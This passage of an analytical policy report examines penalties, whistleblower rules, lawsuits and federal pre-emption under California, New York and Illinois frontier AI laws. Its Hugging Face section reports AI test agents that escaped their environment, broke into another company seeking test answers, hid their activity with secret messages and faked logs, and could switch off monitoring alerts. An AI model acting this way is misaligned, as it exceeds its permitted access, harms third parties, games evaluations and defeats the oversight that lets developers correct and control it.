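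The published documents also lacked the detail needed to settle the dispute. Readers could see that OpenAI's proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy, but they could not repeat the tests or question the experts who confirmed the result. SB 53 does not assign that work to any public body. San Francisco Public Press noted that the law also gives the government no authority to review what a developer redacts, although SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request the unredacted text. The Attorney General can still subpoena records, but only after deciding that an investigation is worthwhile.

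Lawmakers do not seem to have learned much from the documents either. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, more than seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Evidence from the Hugging Face attack did change minds that summer, but the attack fell outside the law's reporting rules and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. A month later OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, asked California to extend it to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

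It may be too early to judge SB 53. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General on tips from whistleblowers. Both reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so they could show that violations are common without identifying who commits them. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to assess the law and predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

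Other developers saw OpenAI face an accusation of breaking its framework, answer that the wording was ambiguous, and go on selling the model with no visible penalty. If Anthropic is right that developers hold back when they trust their rivals to do the same, this gave them less reason to hold back.

### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

An employee could have settled some of the questions about GPT-5.3-Codex, such as whether the safeguards existed and whether anyone inside OpenAI interpreted the framework as the Midas Project did. SB 53 protects only "covered employees" from retaliation, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and the law bans any rule or contract that would stop them.

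The final amendments greatly narrowed this protection. Earlier drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The experts Newsom had commissioned for advice also wanted contractors and third parties included. The Assembly committee noted that outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, lost their protection. They are among the people most likely to have relevant information in a dispute over test quality.

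Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the narrower version. He said that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protection unfairly against companies, which had legitimate worries about trade secrets and public exposure.

According to the committee's analysis, a covered employee may report two things: a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, and a violation of the Act. Neither requires an injury first. San Francisco Public Press also reported that employees are mostly protected only after harm has occurred, which the analysis does not support. The newspaper seems to have relied on the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly does require harm. But that definition determines which employees the law covers, not what they may report. Since breaking a framework violates the Act, a member of OpenAI's safety staff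 who thought the company had done so could have told the Attorney General before anyone was hurt.

An engineer outside the safety team may also have some protection. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, and under SB 53 a developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework. The engineer would have less protection for reporting a danger that violated no rule, which the experts had identified as a gap in existing law.

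SB 53's whistleblower protections may still not persuade anyone to come forward. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue, but can win only a court order and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The law protects salary and benefits but does not mention the threat to cancel a departing employee's shares, which William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, described to the US Senate in 2024. An employee with about $1.5 million in stock, the average award at OpenAI, could lose more than the maximum fine on the company.

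SB 53 also offers no reward for a successful tip. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. If California adopted the same percentages, a tip about a single violation could earn at most $300,000. A higher cap on fines would allow larger rewards, which might do more to help detect violations than the fines themselves do to deter them.

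### Lawsuits under other laws

The defenders' remaining argument is that courts will punish serious misconduct under older laws, using SB 53's documents as evidence. California did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, and mentions none under SB 53. Bonta is also seeking two remedies that SB 53 does not provide. He wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

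The suit gives the defenders some support. Bonta argues in part that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and a law that makes companies publish such promises gives the state more statements to hold them to. The prospect of losing profits is also a far greater threat to a developer than a $1 million fine, because the potential loss grows with the gain.

But the state sued only after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, four months before the suit. Nobody has reported a comparable harm from GPT-5.3-Codex. Most developers that skip a safeguard will be lucky and cause no such harm. A court then has no nuisance to stop, and it is much harder to show which profits came from the omission. The only specific sanction in California law for these developers is still the one in section 22757.15.

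## The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit concerns an attack that happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well some experimental models could hack. AI agents running on those models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents got into five customer datasets. Hugging Face thinks they were looking for the answers to the test.

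KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to OpenAI's testing. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks working full-time on the response, according to Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*.

### From a warning letter to a lawsuit

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to Sam Altman that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told OpenAI to keep all relevant documents in eleven categories and not to punish employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop testing its models on complex attacks until it could show it had such tests under control.

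The letter could not force OpenAI to stop the tests, because that takes a court order. But it protected the evidence, because a company that destroys documents after such a warning risks court sanctions. This made any violation a little easier to prove later.

California did not sign. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation in early September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a formal demand for information, on 30 September. By then he was also asking about other incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, 18 weeks after the attack.

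Bonta had some reason to hesitate before suing OpenAI, because the company's growth supports California's budget. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times.

California essentially blames the attack on the incentive to race. Bonta cites a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs. According to Clubic's summary, staff spotted an agent on the internet on 26 May, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and a service the agents were misusing broke down on 4 July. Testing resumed on 7 July, allegedly without closer monitoring.

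If OpenAI had stopped in June to investigate, it might have lost two weeks, worth between $50 million and $1.35 billion by the earlier estimates. Those figures may be too high, because pausing tests of one of the models would not have directly delayed a launch. That model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026).

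### Why SB 53 did not reach the attack

The attack clearly falls outside three of the four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report under SB 53.

| Incident that SB 53 makes reportable | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights or alters them, causing death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | Harm far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
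| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

According to Mission Local, the agents hid what they were doing by leaving each other secret messages and faking parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply. The state would still have had to show that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the Office of Emergency Services thought the attack did not meet the threshold for a report. OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" would have helped anyone arguing that it did.

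In early October, OpenAI also disclosed that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, the Associated Press reported. This comes closer to the fourth definition. California keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI also reported this to the state.

Two other parts of SB 53 may reach further than the reporting rule. One requires developers to send the state summaries of internal-use risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. OpenAI may have described this sort of danger to California before the attack, although it is unclear whether a test counts as internal use. The law requires an assessment but leaves the security of the test itself to the developer.

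The other is the duty to follow a published framework. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. If any of those policies are part of its framework, breaking them would violate SB 53 even though the attack was not reportable.

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act. He has a good case, since the bill's penalties did not depend on anyone being injured. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have equalled the low estimate of what a two-week head start is worth. California would still have had to prove property damage or an imminent risk to public safety.

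OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but on 22 August the company proposed an extension of SB 53 that would close the gap. Developers would have to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The rule would cover conduct much like the Hugging Face attack, without requiring an injury. It would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so OpenAI would lose less ground to them by testing more carefully.

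### The laws California used instead

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public officials to act against a public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the introduction cites SB 53, and none of the press accounts of the 31-page filing describes a claim under it. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state can use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful.

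Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state mainly accuses OpenAI of deception, alleging that it falsely assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. A broken promise of this kind is easier to prove than a violation of a technical standard, because the state only has to compare what OpenAI said with what it did. A developer could protect itself by promising less, just as it could write a vaguer framework under SB 53.

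A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a polluting factory. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value. OpenAI could reply that the attack ended in July and that it has since changed its methods. This is probably why the state puts so much weight on other incidents, including one on 20 September in which an agent again left its test environment.

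Neither law has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, so both can apply before a catastrophe. But neither specifies in advance how securely a developer must run a test. A company that does not know what security is required may be too careful or may assume that no court will rule against it.

### What the suit could cost OpenAI

The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control is one violation, the penalty for 80 of them would be $200,000, or $400,000 if both named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, pay for each one. OpenAI's annual revenue run rate in September was about $50 billion, an unaudited figure. At that rate, the company takes in $400,000 in about four minutes.

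The penalty is much larger if the court counts people or messages. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted the company's misleading communications and set a penalty of $1,250 for each. If each of OpenAI's two companies paid $2,500 per misled customer, the total would match the low estimate of the value of a two-week head start at 10,000 customers, the middle estimate at 50,000 and the high estimate at 270,000. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, far more than any of these counts.

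It would be hard to show that this many customers were misled, though. Patients and doctors relied on Johnson & Johnson's material when choosing an implant, but few people subscribe to ChatGPT because of what OpenAI says about its test environments. A judge can also set a much lower penalty per violation, as the judge in the Johnson & Johnson case did.

The table compares the possible sanctions with the head-start estimates of $50 million, $250 million and $1.35 billion. The customer numbers and the SB 53 violations are hypothetical.

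| What the court does | Cost to OpenAI | Compared with a two-week head start |
|---|---|---|
| Counts 80 losses of control, one defendant | $200,000 | 0.4% of the low estimate |
| Counts 80 losses of control, both defendants | $400,000 | 0.8% of the low estimate |
| Finds 80 violations of SB 53 at the maximum | $80 million | above the low estimate, a third of the middle one |
| Counts 100,000 misled customers, both defendants | $500 million | twice the middle estimate |
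| Counts a million misled customers, both defendants | $5 billion | nearly four times the high estimate |
| Takes away the profit from the head start | $50 million to $1.35 billion | equal to the gain |
| Orders changes that delay a release by four weeks | $100 million to $2.7 billion | twice the gain |

The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, 400 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law. Eighty SB 53 violations could therefore bring $80 million in penalties, and the expected penalty would outweigh the low estimate if the state had at least a 63% chance of winning on all 80. This calculation is hypothetical because few, if any, of the 80 incidents would have been reportable under SB 53, and breaching a framework might count as one violation no matter how many incidents resulted.

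Disgorgement, the order to give up profits, takes back only what the company made, so a company with any chance of escaping it still profits on average. Suppose the head start was worth $250 million and the state has a 30% chance of winning. The expected loss from disgorgement is $75 million. If a win would also bring penalties for misleading 100,000 customers, those add an expected $150 million, for a total of $225 million, which is still less than the gain.

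A court would also have trouble deciding what OpenAI's profits are. The company had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face itself brought in no money, so the state would have to trace income to faster development or to customers who believed the safety promises. OpenAI could challenge every step of that calculation.

An injunction avoids these problems because the state doesn't have to put a price on anything. It would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The equipment would cost little by OpenAI's standards. The delay could hurt it far more, because its rivals would not be under the same order and could release models while OpenAI rebuilt its tests. But OpenAI says it has already strengthened its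 safeguards. If it has done most of what the court would order, an injunction would add little burden.

The statutory penalty for ignoring an injunction is also low. The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum of $6,000 for each intentional violation, and each day counts separately. Contempt of court is the greater threat because it allows a judge to increase sanctions until the company obeys.

The nuisance claim could also require OpenAI to pay for removing the danger. In 2014 a California court ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove lead paint from homes, in a nuisance case that began in 2000. After appeals, the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The OpenAI case involves no homes to clean up, so any such payment would probably be smaller. But the lead paint case shows how long a company can delay payment. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $305 million due in 19 years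 is worth about $50 million today.

### How the incidents came to light

The Hugging Face attack became public because the agents attacked a company that could recognise an AI attack and was willing to talk about it. A hospital or a small business might have noticed nothing or blamed ordinary criminals. No regulator helped discover the attack.

The other incidents were even harder to see from outside. OpenAI had published only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it acknowledged to investigators, according to Xinhua. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that outside researchers had not found that many either. So about a third of the known incidents were public before the lawsuit. If the state had a 30% chance of winning a case about any one of the public incidents, the probability of a penalty for an incident would be about 10%, and a fine would have to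 be ten times the gain to deter. At the low estimate of the gain from a two-week head start, that fine would be $500 million.

OpenAI supplied the number 80, and nobody has confirmed that all 80 cases were cyberattacks. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California accusa*, the company says that most of the incidents in its own review were of low severity and that none reached the scale of the Hugging Face attack. The 27 cases it published may be the ones it considered serious. The state sees the difference between 27 and 80 as evidence that OpenAI misled the public.

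Counting incidents this way could also discourage companies from looking for them. A developer that reviews its logs thoroughly finds more losses of control, and each one it admits can become a violation. This hardly matters at $2,500 per violation, but at SB 53's maximum of $1 million, admitting 80 incidents instead of the 27 already public would add $53 million to the possible fine. Polinsky and Shavell's lower penalty for violators who confess would reduce this problem, but neither of California's laws gives a fixed discount for confessing.

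The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI has told the investigators. The California Attorney General accuses it of refusing to describe the full range of incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents, and later sent material that was already public and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it gave the Attorney General and his staff several technical briefings, answered their questions and offered more meetings. The company has also published a technical report and an independent study and notified the organisations affected.

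Both accounts could be accurate. A company can choose what to explain in a briefing, while internal emails could show who saw the alert of 27 June and why testing resumed. The suit makes it easier for the state to get such evidence, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The European AI Office was also dissatisfied with the documents it had received, and sent OpenAI further questions ten days before California sued.

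Companies have an incentive to withhold evidence when the penalty for the underlying conduct is much larger than the penalty for withholding it. If OpenAI's files contained proof of 100,000 violations, handing them over could cost $500 million, while responding slowly to a subpoena would mostly add legal fees and risk annoying the judge. Any company in OpenAI's position would face this incentive, and its existence does not show that OpenAI acted on it.

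### OpenAI's defence and where the case stands

OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri told NPR that California seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. NPR reported that Anthropic and Meta have both admitted that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. Bonta has sued neither company, but he said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

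A state with limited staff will usually start with the most serious case, and an attack by 700 agents on another company for more than two days is a reasonable choice. But the suit's effect on the race depends on whether other companies also change how they test. If only OpenAI has to, its rivals gain part of what it loses, and they learn that a company can admit an escape without being sued. If its rivals expect to be sued next, the suit could make all of them more careful without a second case.

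Florida also sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, asking for up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general has since asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight. Such an order would threaten OpenAI's release dates more directly than any penalty in the California case. At least seven other states are suing OpenAI over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry.

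No court has yet decided whether OpenAI deceived anyone or created a public nuisance. In early December, the state's complaint of 16 November was still the latest public step in the case. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer may not come before mid-December.

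## New York, Illinois and the federal challenge to state laws

California took OpenAI to court only after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but New York and Illinois have passed laws that let outsiders examine a developer's safety work before anything goes wrong. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and use most of SB 53's definitions, including the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. They cap fines at a few million dollars, and the federal government may override them before either has led to a case.

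### How New York's fines shrank

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December, after the legislature had agreed to change it. The changes, made in early 2026, replaced the whole text. The table compares the original bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the replacement, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

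| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $30 million | $3 million |
| Injunctions | Attorney General can seek them | not mentioned |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | developer may not deploy them | no ban |
| Test records | detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | published summaries only |
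| Unredacted safety plan | Attorney General can see it on request | developer keeps it for five years |

Removing the ban on releasing dangerous models may matter more than lowering the fines. The original bill would have made it illegal in itself to release a model too dangerous to pass a proper test, and developers gain most from skipping the test when they have such a model. A court could then have ordered the model off the market through an injunction, adding W, the loss from withdrawal, to the expected penalty. The final law preserves remedies under other laws. New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law, so a persistent offender could still face an injunction.

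The original bill also defined reportable incidents more broadly, to include a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. The final law copies SB 53's narrower list but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days.

New York's cap is the same as California's for a first violation but higher for subsequent ones. If punishment were certain, a developer that gained $50 million from a two-week head start would lose money only after 18 violations at the maximum penalty in New York, compared with more than 50 in California. Under New York's original bill, three violations would have been enough. The penalty clause, New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), does not specify whether several violations in one lawsuit count as "subsequent" or whether the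 state must win a first case before the higher cap applies.

### Registration and the new office

From January, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of oversight to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the law gives the state no explicit power to reject it because a model is unsafe.

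A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the costs, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, which OpenAI takes in about every four minutes at its unaudited September revenue run rate of about $50 billion a year. A state spokesperson would not explain how New York would act against a company that did not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

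Registration helps the state detect violations mainly by funding the office that oversees developers. The state divides its oversight costs among the large developers, so the office can grow without using other taxpayers' money. If the office spent $20 million a year and five developers split that equally, each would pay $4 million, more than the maximum fine for a repeat violation.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of New York's Department of Financial Services. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, joined in September 2026 to administer the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Specialists from the department were already helping, and more staff were due in the months after. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate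 advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the RAISE Act's main penalties. In November, Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to lead enforcement of the Act and other AI laws (Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026)). The unit was still hiring lawyers late that month, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). James had already opened a confidential portal for AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct, which will probably bring more complaints, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, but New York's general whistleblower law covers current and former employees and many contractors, including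 some people SB 53 leaves out.

These offices will receive summaries of the risks of internal use, normally every quarter, but the RAISE Act gives them no right to test a model or see its raw test results. DIGIT can write rules and may consider requiring more reports. How much New York raises p, the probability of a penalty, will depend heavily on how DIGIT uses that power.

### What an Illinois audit can find

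Illinois goes further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. It requires every large developer to hire an independent third party each year to check its compliance with the law's framework requirements. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce them (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

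The developer must send the auditor's report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

An auditor can find violations that outsiders almost never see, such as a developer making five attempts at a dangerous task when its framework promises fifty. The published summary may not show the shortfall, but the test logs will. The earlier estimate for a badly done evaluation in Europe assumed a 20% chance that someone notices and a 50% chance of proving it, which led to a 3% chance of a fine. If an audit raised those two chances to 60% and 70%, the chance of a fine would be about 12%, and the expected penalty at Illinois' $1 million cap would rise from about $28,000 to $118,000.

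The audits may have a larger effect in the European Union, where fines are much larger and the European AI Office can also read the published summaries. If the summaries raised the office's chance of noticing a bad evaluation from 20% to 60% and nothing else changed, the probability of a European fine would rise from about 3% to 8%. Against Anthropic's projected $1.5 billion cap, the expected fine would rise from $42 million to $126 million, more than the middle estimate of the value of a two-week head start in Europe. This assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine and that the developer does not redact the finding.

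Audits also have weaknesses. They check whether a developer followed its own framework, so a vague framework is easy to pass. An annual audit may come many months after a release, long after a typical seven-week lead has ended. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft's *SLED Policy IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's summary, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient, and a clean report would make it harder for a state to prove a violation later. No published summary of SB 315 describes a rule withholding the fee from an auditor that misses a violation.

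### Doubling the odds or doubling the fine

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million from a two-week head start, and a state has a 5% chance of catching it and winning the maximum penalty.

| Change | Probability | Penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Audits double the probability | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Legislators double the cap | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 |
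| Punishment is certain, at the repeat-violation cap | 100% | $3 million | $3 million |

For a company that cares only about the average outcome, doubling the probability of a fine deters as much as doubling its size. Neither would bring the expected fine close to the developer's $50 million gain. Even if every violator paid the $3 million maximum, the developer would keep $47 million.

Better detection increases a developer's expected loss more than a higher penalty cap does if customers would leave over a violation. Suppose a proven violation would cost the developer $100 million in lost business on top of the maximum $1 million penalty. If the probability of proving the violation is 5%, the expected loss is $5.05 million. Doubling the cap raises it to $5.1 million, but doubling the probability raises it to $10.1 million, because customers learn of the violation twice as often.

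Audits would also let a legislature deter with a much smaller fine. At a 3% probability, the fine needed to outweigh $50 million is nearly $1.8 billion. At 12%, it is about $425 million, which is still more than a hundred times what New York or Illinois allows.

### Can three states fine the same conduct?

More than one state could probably penalize a developer for the same skipped test. The RAISE Act's duties apply in addition to those under other laws. The state laws also apply to nearly every leading developer, because they cover any model available to users in California, New York and Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The constitutional ban on double jeopardy mainly concerns criminal punishment and does not prevent two states from punishing the same act. A developer would have a better argument that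 New York should not punish it for a test skipped in San Francisco, because the Supreme Court has limited states' power to punish conduct outside their borders. New York could reply that it was punishing the release of the model in New York by a company that had broken its own framework.

One violation in each state would cost a developer at most $3 million in total. Three violations in each would cost up to $17 million: $3 million in California and $7 million each in New York and Illinois. OpenAI takes in that much in about three hours. For the penalties to exceed the $50 million gain, each state would have to prove eight violations and win the maximum every time.

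Having three enforcers probably matters more than the size of their combined fines. California's budget depends on its AI companies, which may make its Attorney General cautious. If three attorneys general each had an independent 40% chance of suing over a known violation, the chance that at least one would sue would be 78%. In practice their decisions are not independent, because they share evidence and often settle cases together.

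### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law, a power called pre-emption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. President Trump then tried to limit these laws through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

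The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act, which dealt mainly with AI used for decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado rewrote the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

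The most direct threat to the state frontier laws is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the subjects that make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable laws in place, so California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and public nuisance claims.

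The midterm elections changed the prospects for a federal law, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the bill's pre-emption clause so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because Trump can still veto it. If Congress cannot agree, the state laws stay in force.

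### The FTC probe and the White House accord

The federal government has also put some pressure on developers. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes both companies. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, but it usually cannot fine them for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company risks fines if it breaks that order. The investigation could therefore do more to uncover evidence of deception than to punish it.

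On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it is voluntary, carries no fine and cannot be enforced in court. A company that publicly promised an outside auditor and never hired one might still face a lawsuit for deception, like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

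### How the threat weakens a law still in force

A developer deciding whether to break a state law in 2027 has to guess whether the law will still apply when a court rules. Suppose the law has a 15% chance of being overridden each year and a case takes three years. The law has a 61% chance of still applying at the ruling, so an expected penalty of $100,000 falls to about $61,000. The drop would be smaller if Congress let states collect penalties for earlier violations.

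The threat also discourages people from building the system that would catch violators. Audit firms need to hire and train specialists during 2027 to be ready for Illinois' first audits, but they have less reason to do so if Congress may abolish the requirement. Experts may hesitate to join an office with an uncertain future. Penalties could therefore remain unlikely even if Congress never acts. Colorado's retreat suggests that a state may also weaken its own law without a court order, although Colorado had other reasons to reconsider.

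New York may accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, but a developer that chooses that standard and then breaks it still violates New York law. Illinois must designate federal rules that are equivalent to or stricter than its own, including audit rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### The case for one national rule

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that companies operating nationwide need one standard. He warns that states may define AI products differently or impose conflicting requirements, and that the cost falls hardest on small businesses, some of which may withdraw from difficult states (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that pre-emption would be worth about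 $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

These arguments are stronger against the hundreds of other state AI bills than against the frontier laws, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. The three laws also share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer can meet all three laws' deadlines by reporting incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

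A better argument for a national rule is that catastrophes cross state lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad pre-emption, agrees that the federal government should handle such risks. Congress could also set fines in proportion to revenue without worrying that developers would move to another state. But if it overrode the state laws without setting such fines, the country would lose the Illinois audits and gain no stronger deterrent. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. In the formula, that would keep the higher p from Illinois' audits, but F would still be at most $3 million unless Congress went beyond what any state has enacted.

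## Releases delayed or cancelled without a fine

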